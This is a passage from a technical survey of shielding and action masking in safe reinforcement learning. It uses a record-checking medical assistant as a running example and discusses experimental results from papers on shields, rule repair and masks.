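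| The episode ends | 1/6 | 1/24 | 1/720 | 1/(n + 1)! |
| The agent chooses again | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/2ⁿ |
| The shield takes the next required step | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/(n + 1) |

Suppose k steps remain. One action takes the next step, k − 1 actions take later steps, which the shield blocks, and one ends the episode. If a block ends the episode, the agent completes this stage with probability 1/(k + 1). If the agent chooses again after a block, the probability is 1/2. If the shield substitutes the next step for the blocked action, it is k/(k + 1). Multiplying these probabilities over all the stages gives the formulas in the last column.

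These figures are optimistic because they assume the agent has unlimited time. With ten actions and three required steps, an agent choosing at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all three right at the first attempt. A mask leaves eight actions at the first step, nine at the second and ten at the third, which improves the odds only to 1 in 720. Most of the wrong actions are harmless, so the mask does not remove them. Replacing each blocked action with the next required step raises the odds to 6 in 1,000.

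In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) measured this limit in grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one, the agent must reach an exit while avoiding a faster robot. A random agent reached the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one, and a trained agent improved only slightly with the shield. In a maze of traps, a random agent crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one survived and reached the exit in about 47. The shield greatly sped up learning in the maze because crashing was the main obstacle to reaching the exit.

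Other experiments also favour shields. In every scenario that *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) tested, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and they usually learned better. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone to avoid a second drone that might try to hit it. The shielded agent needed a fraction of the training time and never crashed, because the shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone. Shields help less with an ordering constraint, because the agent must still discover the required steps.

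### Choosing a useful replacement

Replacing unchecked advice with a check works well because the designer knows that the check is the next step. In larger tasks the designer may not know the right next step, and a shield's generic safe action, such as making a drone brake or land, can get in the way. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that backup policies designed without regard to the task often hinder progress. It instead uses a planner that looks for recovery actions that are safe and also advance the task.

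*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the agent's own preferences, replacing a blocked action with the permitted action that has the highest Q-value. These values can be misleading early in training. If all estimates start at 0 and the assistant's first check is followed by ending the episode, the estimate for checking falls below 0. "End" then has the highest estimate of the permitted actions, so the shield ends the episode whenever the assistant proposes unchecked advice. This is the worst row of the table, and it lasts until the assistant, while exploring, checks and then gives advice.

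A shield can also block actions that lead to dead ends, states from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. For the assistant, the shield would block "end" until it has given advice. An assistant that chooses actions at random would then always give compliant advice, after three turns on average. Carr and colleagues prove a general version of this result for agents that keep trying every permitted action, but there is no limit on how long reaching the goal may take. An agent that no longer explores could keep checking the record forever without the shield intervening.

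In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) designed a Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shield (STAR), which pushes the agent to make progress. From a map of the possible transitions, an algorithm identifies the actions the agent must never take, those it must eventually stop taking, and groups of actions from which it must keep choosing if it keeps visiting the states where they are available. For each group, the shield counts visits to those states since the agent last took one of the group's actions. It multiplies this count by an enforcement parameter γ (unrelated to the discount factor), adds the result to the probability of the group's actions, and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

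Suppose the assistant sees one patient after another and has fallen into a habit of rechecking. In (question, checked), it checks again with probability 0.98 and advises with probability 0.02. With γ at 0.1, its probability of advising after k visits without advice is

`(0.02 + 0.1k) / (1 + 0.1k)`

This is 11% after one such visit and 51% after ten. A separate threshold removes actions whose probability has become too small, so the assistant eventually has to advise, and the count then returns to zero.

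Anand and colleagues tested STARs on a simulated lunar lander that had learned to land safely but not to aim for the helipad. Over 200 landings, the unshielded lander landed on the pad 10.5% of the time. A shield that only blocked actions leading out of the area or to a landing off the pad raised this to 31%, and STARs raised it to 87%. Successful landings were slowest with the blocking shield, taking an average of 8,082 steps, compared with 5,868 without a shield and 4,650 with STARs.

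The guidance lowers reward when the required behaviour conflicts with the task. In 383 randomly generated grid worlds, raising γ made a robot visit a required area more often but moved its average reward further from the optimum. These experiments applied STARs to already trained policies. The same guidance seems likely to help a learner by producing more completed episodes to learn from, but the experiments did not test this.

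### Which action gets the credit?

When a post-shield replaces an assistant's advice with a check, the environment receives a different action from the one the assistant proposed. The learner then has to attribute the reward to one of the two actions.

Suppose the proposal gets the credit. In (question, unchecked), proposing "advise" then incurs a penalty of 0.1 and leads to a checked record, for a total return of 0.9. Proposing to check has the same value. Since the shield checks either way, the assistant has no incentive to learn to check.

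Crediting the proposed action does no harm as long as the shield always makes the same substitution. Könighofer and Bloem's team point out that a fixed shield and its environment together form an ordinary MDP, so algorithms that converge on MDPs still converge. Crediting the proposal can even help an assistant without memory. If the assistant proposes advice at every step, the shield replaces the first proposal with a check and allows the second, for a return of 0.9. Without the shield, no memoryless policy could comply with the constraint and earn that much.

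Learning becomes harder when the shield's substitute for a blocked action varies. If the shield chooses at random between checking and ending, a proposal to advise is worth 0.9 half the time and 0 the rest. The learner receives noisy returns that average 0.45, although each executed action has a predictable value. If the shield changes its substitution during training, estimates learned under the earlier substitution become wrong.

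Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action the shield chose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends training the critic on the executed action. The reasoning is sound, but neither work measures how much the change improves learning.

The correction is simple in Q-learning because the update can use whichever action the environment received. "Check" then gets the right value, but "advise" in the state (question, unchecked) gets no update, so an assistant that starts with a high estimate for "advise" will keep proposing it. Penalizing the blocked proposal fixes this by lowering that estimate.

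Methods that adjust the policy's probabilities directly need more care because they usually assume that the policy itself drew the action. Suppose the assistant's probabilities before a check are 98% advise, 1% check and 1% end, and the shield turns every proposal to advise into a check. The environment then receives a check 99% of the time, although the policy would draw one only 1% of the time. Treating those checks as the policy's own choices skews the update towards checking. If the shield substituted "end" instead, the same error would push the assistant towards giving up.

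A mask avoids the mismatch. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) gives the formula:

`π_shielded(a | s) = π(a | s) × S(s, a) / Z`

Here π is the original policy, S is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. The assistant now has a 1/2 probability of checking and a 1/2 probability of ending, and the learner can use those probabilities in its update. Several popular algorithms have versions that accept a mask. A post-shield is easier to add to algorithms that don't, which is one reason designers still use post-shields.

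### When the shield comes off

A shielded assistant never observes what happens when it gives unchecked advice. If its network has learned that advice earns 1 after a check, it may well predict a similar return for unchecked advice, because it uses the same weights for both situations. That prediction would be higher than the 0.9 from checking first. Nothing corrects the error while the shield is on, so the assistant gives unchecked advice once the shield is off.

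In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in a two-player version of the computer game Snake, where the shield blocked moves that risked a collision. They also tried informed shields, which give the learner a negative reward for every action they block, including actions the agent did not propose. In the advice example, an informed shield would lower the estimated value of unchecked advice without letting the assistant give any.

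One agent's rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent. The table shows its wins in 1,000 games after training. The strict shield blocked moves with more than a 1% risk of collision, and the lenient shield blocked moves with more than a 50% risk. All games with a shield used the strict one.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
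| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient informed shield | 741 | 925 |

All three shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one but did worse after the shield was removed. The penalties recovered less than half of the loss. The researchers suggest this may be because the shield penalises moves that might lead to a crash several steps later, which makes it harder for the agent to connect the penalty with the danger. The advice rule should be easier to learn, since the blocked action is itself the violation.

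Informed shields could also have the same problem as ordinary penalties. Every episode starts unchecked, so the assistant would receive a penalty for advice in every episode, and shared weights could spread the penalty's effect to checked advice. In Snake, the penalties did not slow training, and the lenient informed shield slightly improved training for a more cautious agent. But a Snake agent can avoid the blocked moves without losing its only source of reward.

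Carr and colleagues tried removing the shield gradually. They trained agents with it for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0, so that the agents began to experience the penalties for unsafe actions. They counted violations over 5,000 episodes and averaged the counts across six tasks. After training, agents that had lost the shield suddenly committed 502 violations, compared with 5 for those that had lost it gradually and 1,023 for those that had never had one.

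During training, removing the shield gradually led to 27 violations, and removing it suddenly led to 1,867. The gap is partly because a partly active shield still blocks many unsafe actions, but the difference after training suggests that the agents had also learned to avoid most of those actions. Since even gradual removal caused some violations, the assistant's shield should be phased out only with simulated patients. The assistant's reward must also include a penalty for unchecked advice, or it will learn to skip the check once the shield is gone.

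The simpler option is to leave the shield on. With it on, the four agents in the Snake experiment won between 906 and 925 games, so their different training hardly mattered. But adding a shield only after training can also hurt performance. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained under a shield outperformed agents that got one afterwards, because the latter had learned strategies that conflicted with it. For instance, an assistant trained on reward alone always advises at once. If a shield blocked that action and ended the episode, the assistant's return would fall from 1 to 0.

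### Rules that block too much

Sometimes learning stalls because the rule is impossible to satisfy, even though the learner is working properly. Suppose a hospital requires an assistant to have checked the records within the last second before it gives advice, but the record system takes two seconds to answer. All the assistant's advice will be blocked, so the violation count will be zero throughout, and its best policy will be to end every episode at once. No change to the rewards or the training method will help.

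Less extreme strictness still reduces performance. Könighofer and Bloem's team trained a delivery drone on a windy route between buildings, using shields that allowed a crash risk of 0%, 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps. Under the zero-risk shield, the drone learned to fly the long way round and earned less reward. Under the other two, it learned faster and earned more than with the zero-risk shield or no shield, though the looser limits allowed more crashes. For an ordering constraint, designers set the strictness by choosing how long a check stays valid and which steps must come first.

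A rule can also become too strict when the environment changes. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that revises its rules when this happens. GR(1), or Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, is a restricted form of LTL. Each specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the agent must meet if those assumptions hold. Software can compute a shield from such a specification in polynomial time.

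One test uses a mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high, and it must stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, running the pump breaks one guarantee and leaving it off breaks the other, so the shield has no permitted action.

The repair procedure first weakens the assumption just enough to allow what has happened. It then tests whether the agent can still meet every guarantee, and weakens a guarantee only if the agent cannot. In the pump example, the repaired rule requires pumping in high water only when there is no methane.

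Georgescu and colleagues trained agents while the original assumption held, then tested them in a mine where it failed. Over ten runs, agents with the repairing shield followed the repaired rules in every test and earned an average reward of −765. A fixed controller built from the same repaired rules also complied but earned only −1,018, because it could not adapt its pumping to the reward. Agents with no shield earned more, −672, but failed to comply.

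In a second test, based on the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine's oxygen ran out faster than the specification assumed. The repair kept the rule against running out of oxygen but dropped the requirement to visit depths the submarine could no longer reach safely. Agents with the repaired shield never ran out of oxygen and scored 58.8 on average. Two methods that limit violations through constrained optimisation, without blocking actions, were just as safe but scored only 20 and 22 because they learned very cautious policies. A shield built with the correct oxygen model from the start scored highest, at 75.6.

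In both tests the assumption failed only after training, so the results show that repair can rescue a deployed agent, but not whether it can restart stalled learning. Repair can also relax the wrong guarantee. Suppose the assistant must check the records before advising and must eventually advise, on the assumption that the record system works. If the system goes down, the assistant cannot meet both requirements. Relaxing either one would make the specification achievable, but a hospital would want to relax the duty to advise. The designer therefore has to specify that the repair may not relax the requirement to check first.

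## How does a shield decide what to block?

Software works backwards from violations to find the actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues brought this method to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, posted in 2017 and published in 2018. Two of them had helped propose shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that continually respond to inputs.

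### From a rule to a game

The first step is to translate the rule into a safety automaton. For the advice rule, this is the monitor described earlier, whose only unsafe state is "violated".

The designer also supplies an abstraction, which is a simplified model of the environment. For each action, it lists everything the environment might do next, without probabilities. It can leave out details the rule does not depend on, such as the content of the patient's question. It must include every event that happens in practice, and it may include some that never happen.

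Software then pairs the states of the automaton with the states of the abstraction, much as in a product MDP, and treats the result as a game between the agent and the environment. The agent picks an action, and the environment picks any response the model allows. The agent loses if the automaton ever reaches an unsafe state. Because the environment is an opponent in this game, the shield has to guard against its worst possible response, however unlikely.

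The next step is to find the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. Könighofer and colleagues call the states outside W dangerous. Their algorithm first marks the unsafe states as dangerous. It then repeatedly adds every state where, whichever action the agent takes, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a state already marked dangerous. It stops when a pass adds nothing new. Its running time is linear in the size of the game.

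The shield then permits the actions that are certain to stay in the winning region:

`permitted(g) = {a : every state that can follow a from g is in W}`

Pre-shields and post-shields both apply this test.

### Why a plain ordering rule needs no lookahead

For the advice rule, the backward search ends after one pass. An assistant in the "unchecked" state can check the record or end the episode, and neither breaks the rule. "Violated" is therefore the only dangerous state, and the shield only has to block unchecked advice.

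The shield also needs no lookahead when checks can go stale. Someone else may change the record and return the monitor to "unchecked", but the assistant can always wait before advising. If an agent always has an action that cannot break the rule, the shield needs no lookahead and blocks exactly the same actions as a pure-past action mask, which depends only on what has already happened.

### Adding a deadline

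Waiting is no longer harmless once advice is due by a fixed time. Suppose the assistant must advise by turn 4, and on each turn it can check, advise or wait. Checking takes two turns, one to request the record and one to read it, and any further check only uses up a turn. Waiting replaces "end" because ending the episode without advice would miss the deadline.

The deadline turns the requirement to advise into a safety property, because missing the deadline violates the requirement at a definite step. A shield can therefore enforce both the deadline and the ordering rule, which also rules out vacuous compliance.

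The state of the game consists of the turn number and how far the check has got. Working backwards from turn 4:

- At turn 4, the assistant has to advise immediately. If it has not read the record, advising breaks the ordering rule and anything else misses the deadline. Both "not requested" and "requested" are dangerous.
- At turn 3, an assistant that has not requested the record can reach only those two dangerous states or give unchecked advice, so its state is dangerous too. An assistant that has requested the record can still read it and advise at turn 4.
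- At turn 2, an assistant that has not requested the record can still do so and reach a safe state. The search finds no new dangerous states and stops.

The table gives the permitted actions in each state.

| Turn | Record not requested | Record requested | Record read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | check, wait | cannot occur | cannot occur |
| 2 | check | check, wait | cannot occur |
| 3 | dangerous | check | check, wait, advise |
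| 4 | dangerous | dangerous | advise |

At the start, the assistant has four turns and needs three, so it has one to spare. If it waits at turn 1, the shield forbids waiting at turn 2. If it requests the record at turn 1, it can use the spare turn at turn 2 or turn 3. A mask that blocked only immediate violations would let the assistant wait at turns 1, 2 and 3, and by turn 4 every action would break one of the two requirements.

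So far, each action has had only one possible outcome. Now suppose the first attempt to read the record may come back empty. In the worst case the assistant needs all four turns, so the shield forbids waiting at turn 1, even if empty replies are rare. If the first attempt succeeds, the assistant has a spare turn again. If two attempts may come back empty, the starting state is dangerous, and no shield can guarantee compliance.

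### Soundness and minimal interference

A shield is sound if every trace the agent can produce under it complies with the rule. It is minimally interfering if it blocks only actions after which compliance could no longer be guaranteed. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) obtains both properties by computing a maximally permissive winning strategy, which allows every sequence of states that any other winning strategy allows.

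In the deadline example without empty replies, a shield that never let the assistant wait would be sound but would block a harmless wait at turn 1. One that always let the assistant wait would interfere less but be unsound.

The shield is sound because software computes the winning region so that every state in it has at least one action that leads only to states in the region. The shield permits only such actions, so an agent that starts in the region and takes only permitted actions never leaves it and always has a permitted action to take.

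The shield interferes minimally because it blocks only actions that any sound shield would have to block. If it blocks an action, the environment must have some sequence of responses, all allowed by the model, that forces a violation after that action. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment in which every response the model allows has a positive probability, so the blocked action carries some risk of a violation no matter what the agent does afterwards. This could be the real environment, given what has been observed so far, so a sound shield has to block the action.

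What counts as minimal interference therefore depends on the model. If the record system never returns an empty reply, there is no need to forbid the wait at turn 1, but a shield built from the more cautious model will still forbid it.

A shield's soundness also depends on its model of the environment. If the environment does something the model rules out, Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won, since the agent only has to play correctly in environments that fit the model. The shield then stops blocking anything. For example, if the model allows one empty reply and the record system returns two, the shield would permit unchecked advice. A hospital would be wiser to add a separate rule for that case, such as handing the patient to a person.

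### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues' running example is the hot-water tank mentioned earlier, with its three-second rule for the valve. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The abstraction has 100 water levels, and the rule's automaton has six states, which record the valve's setting and how recently it changed. Combining them gives 600 states, and the game adds one for errors and one for behaviour outside the model, for a total of 602.

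The resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could let in up to 6 litres, and the automaton treats any level above 99 litres as unsafe. Opening the valve at 95 litres wouldn't immediately break a rule, just as waiting at turn 2 doesn't for the assistant.

The researchers tested shields on six tasks. *Seaquest* appears only in the 2017 version, and the game modelled on Pac-Man only in the 2018 version.

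| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid | Never hit a wall, and never stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds | Only unshielded agents earned negative rewards, and the shielded agent tended to learn faster |
| Robot in a 15×9 grid | Never hit a wall or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only one shielded agent found the best path |
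| Car driving round a block | Never hit a wall | 2 seconds | The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one still crashed at the end of training |
| Water tank | The rules above | Under 1 second | All agents reached the best policy, shielded ones much sooner |
| *Seaquest* | Surface before oxygen runs out, and don't surface without divers while there is enough oxygen | Not stated | The shield prevented violations without changing how well the agent learned |
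| Game modelled on Pac-Man | Never touch the ghost | Under 7 seconds | The shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode |

In the 15×9 grid, some agents could submit a ranked list of three actions, and the shield chose the first safe one. The agent that found the best path submitted such lists and was not penalized for blocked proposals. Agents that submitted one action at a time, or were penalized for blocked proposals, settled on worse paths. Such a penalty can stop an agent from proposing the same blocked action forever, as described above, but here it seems to have led agents to worse paths.

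In the 9×9 grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty never reached the highest reward, although one with the ordinary penalty did.

These results show that the method works on small tasks with accurate models. They are weaker evidence of how much faster a shielded agent usually learns, because the researchers did not report how many runs they used to produce the learning curves. The tasks also did not test whether a shield can enforce an ordering constraint. Both grid robots had to visit coloured regions in a set order, but that order was part of the rewarded task, so the shield did not enforce it.

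### What synthesis costs

The doubly exponential growth mentioned earlier comes from how software usually builds a safety automaton. The software first builds a nondeterministic automaton, which can be in several states at once and can have about 2ⁿ states for a formula of length n. A shield needs a deterministic automaton, which is always in exactly one state, so the software then creates one state for every possible set of the original states. The resulting automaton has up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, or about 4 billion when n is 5.

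*Model checking of safety properties* (2001) shows how to avoid this growth when only verifying a finished system. For synthesis, the worst case is unavoidable, according to *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023). That paper reduces the computation needed in practice by describing the automaton with logical formulas instead of listing its states. The description is only exponential in size, although the automaton can still have doubly exponentially many states. In the experiments in *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017), listing the states beat two general-purpose tools on small formulas, but the symbolic method performed best overall.

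The advice formula `(not advise) W check` has four symbols, so the bound is 65,536 states, but its monitor has only three.

Rules about the recent past can also make the game larger. Cano and colleagues study limits on quantities such as speed and acceleration, which a shield can evaluate only by comparing several successive positions. They show that remembering k states is enough to enforce a rule about k + 1 successive states, and that in general remembering fewer is not. Their faster algorithm handles the speed limit first, discards the histories that already lose under it, and considers acceleration only for the rest.

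A shield can enforce some rules about the past with much less memory than a full record of recent actions would take. Suppose a check expires after five turns and there are three possible actions each turn. Recording the last five actions takes 3⁵ = 243 states, but a monitor that counts the turns since the last check needs only a few.

For most tasks, the size of the environment model is a bigger problem than the rule. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle models with billions of states, but warn that real applications may need far more. Leaving out irrelevant features makes the model smaller. For example, a delivery drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the drone's destination if the rule is only about collisions.

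### Building the model

Alshiekh and colleagues considered the need for a model the main drawback of their method. They argued that some model is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, because without one there is no way to tell which actions are safe. The plain advice rule needs almost no model, since it depends only on the assistant's own actions, but the deadline rule requires knowing how long the record system can take.

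Until recently, designers also had to write their own code to connect a shield to a learning agent. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that removes much of this work. It builds on Tempest, an existing tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete steps, and mentions Uppaal Tiga as a tool for games with clocks.

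With TempestPy, the designer writes a model and a safety property and sets a limit on acceptable risk. Before training, the library calculates the risk of every action in every state of the model. During training, a short function supplied by the designer translates each observation into a model state. The library then either masks the unsafe actions in that state or replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it.

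Pranger and Könighofer also extended MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, with slippery floors and moving opponents. Their version, MiniGridSafe, generates the model automatically. In one test, the agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava, and its shield limited the risk of each action to 1% or 0.1%. On average over five runs, agents with either shield earned high rewards early and rarely touched the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training.

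In another test, an opponent patrolled the grid and the shield allowed no risk. The model assumed the opponent would always make the worst possible move. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent and kept earning low rewards.

These tests favour shields because the software generates the model from the environment itself, so the two always match. A model of a hospital's record system would have to come from documentation or measurements, which could be wrong. Tempest still lists every state individually, which limits it to small models.

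### Deadlines for moving robots

A robot moving through continuous space has no short list of states to work through, but a shield can still compare the time left with the time needed. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, do this for robots that must reach moving targets by set times. For the next target, they compute

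`time left − (worst-case distance) / (top speed − largest disturbance)`

The worst-case distance is the current distance plus the farthest the target could move in the time left. The value corresponds to the assistant's spare turns. As it approaches zero, a controller changes the learner's chosen movement only as much as needed for the robot to reach the target in time. For several targets in sequence, the calculation also includes the travel between them.

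In one simulation, the robot had to visit a moving charging station at least once in every 90 steps while learning to reach and monitor a goal. It met this requirement in 99.56% of training episodes. A harder version required periodic charging and timed visits to two randomly moving targets, and the robot succeeded in 95.2% of episodes. In both cases it earned less reward than an unconstrained robot because it had to keep leaving the area where the rewards were.

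Most of the failures were late arrivals. When the robot cannot move fast enough, the controller relaxes the constraint instead of stopping, and a theorem bounds the delay in terms of how much the constraint is relaxed. A robot that reaches its charger slightly late may suffer no harm. A designer could similarly allow the assistant to give advice late, but must not relax the ordering rule, or the assistant could skip the check to meet its deadline.

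### Does a permitted action always exist?

A rule is realizable if the agent can comply with it whatever the environment does. In the finite games above, this holds when the starting state is in the winning region. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a similar property of the shield itself, in addition to soundness. After following any compliant policy up to any point, the agent must still have a way to continue that complies against every adversary.

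Shields that only test each proposed action against a list of rules lack this guarantee. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a shield on a simulated robot that navigates with distance sensors. One set of rules prevented collisions. Another stopped the robot from going in circles by forbidding it to repeat an action in the same place and orientation within a certain number of steps. Because movements are continuous, the shield treated similar ones as the same action.

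With coarse groups and a memory of 100 steps, the robot reached a point with no permitted action in 336 of 500 test episodes. With much finer groups, this never happened in 500 episodes. However, a formal check showed that the finer version was also unrealizable, meaning that the shield would have no action to permit in some situations that the tests had not reached.

This check runs before deployment, whereas the repair method of Georgescu and colleagues revises a specification after its assumptions fail. No algorithm can complete the check for every continuous rule that depends on history. Kim and colleagues therefore consider only rules for which the current state and action determine everything relevant about the next state, and prove that the check always gives an answer for these.

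Using rules that had passed the check, they tested five versions of the robot in 500 runs each. The most dangerous version, which had no access to its sensors, collided in 78% of runs without a shield and reached its target in 22%. The collision rules eliminated collisions and raised its success rate to 40%, but the robot often moved back and forth until time ran out. Adding the rule against repetition raised success to 47%, and replacing each blocked action with the most similar safe one raised it to 69%.

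In the last two settings, the robot again collided in about 1% of runs. The distance sensors point in only some directions, and some obstacles lay in the gaps between them. The check had shown that the rules always left a permitted action, but the rules could only account for obstacles that the sensors detected.

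## When does blocking cost no performance?

The best policy that follows the advice rule earns 0.9, and the best policy that ignores it earns 1. No way of enforcing the rule can recover the missing 0.1, because it comes only from skipping the check. A mask or shield can at most preserve the 0.9, so a masked agent should be compared with that figure.

The loss in return depends on the rewards. If the penalty for a check were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the best compliant policy would earn 0.6, a loss of 0.4. If the penalty were more than 1, the best compliant policy would be to end at once, and the whole reward for advice would be lost. Some rules cause no loss because the actions they forbid never lead to the highest return.

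### One formula for each action

Varricchione and colleagues introduced pure-past action masking, in which each action has a formula about the past and the agent may take the action only while its formula is true. For the assistant, the formula for "advise" is `once check`. The formulas for "check" and "end" are `true`, since the rule never forbids those actions. Software evaluates the formulas just before each choice, so `once check` means that the assistant has already checked.

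If a change to the record makes earlier checks stale, the formula for "advise" becomes `(not changed) since check`. The software stores the formula's previous value and updates it at each step with one test. The formula is true now if a check has just happened, or if it was true before and the record has not just changed.

| Latest event | `(not changed) since check` | May the assistant advise? |
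|---|---|---|
| The episode starts | false | no |
| The assistant checks the record | true | yes |
| Nothing changes | true | yes |
| Someone edits the record | false | no |
| The assistant checks again | true | yes |

The formulas can refer to facts that the agent does not observe. A hospital could therefore make a mask depend on who edited a record, without redesigning the assistant's inputs.

### Why the best compliant policy survives

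Varricchione and colleagues prove that an agent trained with such a mask can still learn the best policy the mask allows. The proof uses a product MDP like the one described earlier, where each state pairs the environment's state s with v, the truth values of the formulas and all their parts. In state (s, v), the agent can take only the actions whose formulas are true.

If two histories end in the same pair (s, v), the agent can take the same actions after either one, because v includes the truth value of every action's formula. It can also earn the same future rewards, because the mask does not alter the rewards and the next truth values depend only on the current ones and on what happens next. The product is therefore an ordinary MDP. Every ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that needs only the current state, so an agent that remembers its whole history has no advantage over one that sees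 only (s, v).

For the assistant, the mask leaves "check, advise" available, so the best policy under it still earns 0.9.

The proof also assumes that the current state and the facts the mask uses are together enough to predict what comes next. If a colleague edited the record every tenth turn, and neither the state nor those facts tracked the turn number, the best policy might need more memory than the mask provides.

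### What a mask can express, and what it costs

A shield's designer states the rule and software works out which actions are dangerous, whereas a mask's designer has to supply the condition for each action. The mask for the hot-water tank described earlier includes the 93-litre limit in its formula for opening the valve, so a person had to work out the number that the shield's software computed.

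Even so, masks can enforce anything that shields can. To prove this, Varricchione and colleagues start from a finished shield and write a formula for each action. The formula lists the combinations of model state and observation in which the shield always allows the action. Where the shield's decision also depends on the past, the formula also describes exactly the histories after which the shield allows the action. Such a description always exists because an automaton built from an LTL formula cannot do certain kinds of counting, such as distinguishing an odd number of checks from an even one. The theorem assumes that the mask has access to the state of the shield's environment model.

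In the deadline example from the previous section, the formula for "wait" would be

`turn 1 or (turn 2 and once requested) or (turn 3 and once read)`

This mask has the same effect as the shield, but whoever writes it must do the backward reasoning that the shield's software does. A mask therefore suits rules such as the plain advice rule, where the condition for each action is obvious.

Each part of a formula adds one true-or-false feature to the learner's input, so the number of features grows in proportion to the length of the formulas. The number of possible states can double with each feature. For the ten patients in the earlier example, a neural network gets ten more inputs, but a table with a separate value for every state may need 1,024 times as many entries. Even this growth is exponentially better than the worst case for a shield, as Varricchione and colleagues point out. The saving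 depends on short formulas, and a formula extracted from a finished shield can be long because it can contain a clause for every state of that shield.

### A cocktail party and a boat race

In the first of two experiments, a robot serves drinks and snacks to four guests, some of them children, at a cocktail party on a 5×5 grid. It must not give alcohol to a child, or more than one drink and one snack to anyone. The robot cannot tell adults from children and does not remember whom it has served, so a formula on the "serve" action supplies both facts. The experiment compares this method with a restraining bolt, which adds rewards for following the rules but does not block any actions (a later section covers it).

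Varricchione and colleagues trained both agents with the same algorithm in 10 runs of 4,000 episodes, with up to 1,000 steps per episode. The masked agent never broke the rule, while the agent with the restraining bolt committed a median of 164.5 violations, or about one every 24 episodes. The masked agent also earned a higher median reward and learned to complete all four serving tasks sooner. The researchers attribute the faster learning to having fewer actions to choose from. The result shows that a mask can beat one reward-based method, but the researchers did not compare the masked agent's return with the best return possible without breaking the rule.

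In the second experiment, a boat is meant to sail clockwise round an eight-square track with four checkpoints. It loses 1 point per step and gains 3 each time it reaches a checkpoint moving clockwise. A full lap gains 12 points and loses 8, a net 0.5 points per step. Moving back and forth over a single checkpoint gains 3 and loses 2 every two steps, which is the same rate, so the boat has no incentive to complete laps.

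The mask allows a move only if the boat's last checkpoint fits a clockwise lap. For example, the boat may move west only if it last passed the south or east checkpoint. Each boat's score was its clockwise moves minus its anticlockwise ones, with a maximum of 100. Over 10 runs of 200,000 training steps, the masked boat reached 100 and the unmasked one scored 0.

This rule does not reduce reward, and it increases the intended behaviour as much as possible. But the formulas specify the correct direction at every point on the track, so the boat had little left to learn. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a mask can correct a flawed reward than that it helps an agent discover a difficult policy.

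### When the conditions fail

The theorem guarantees that the best compliant policy remains available. An agent may still fail to find it if the agent cannot observe the mask's memory, the mask blocks every action, the rule is wrong, or the learning algorithm does not converge.

Hiding the mask's memory does surprisingly little harm in the running example. As with the post-shield described earlier, an assistant without memory can still earn 0.9. Here it does so by always advising if the mask allows it, checking if not, and ending only when both are blocked.

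Without memory, the assistant no longer does as well when advice requires two separate checks, one of the patient's record and one of their allergies, and each check reduces the reward by 0.1. With memory, it does each check once and earns 0.8. Without memory, an assistant that always chooses the record check over the allergy check will repeat it forever. The best policy without memory chooses between the two at random until the mask allows advice. This policy never breaks the rule, but it sometimes repeats a check unnecessarily, so it takes three checks on average and earns 0.7.

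Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) warn more generally in *RECREG* that, when rules depend on history, a policy that sees only the environment's state may do worse than necessary. *VAM* (2026), which trains language models on chess, makes the mask, the list of permitted actions, an explicit part of the state. That is not enough in the two-check example, where the permitted actions are the same before any check and after one of the two, so the assistant needs the underlying truth values.

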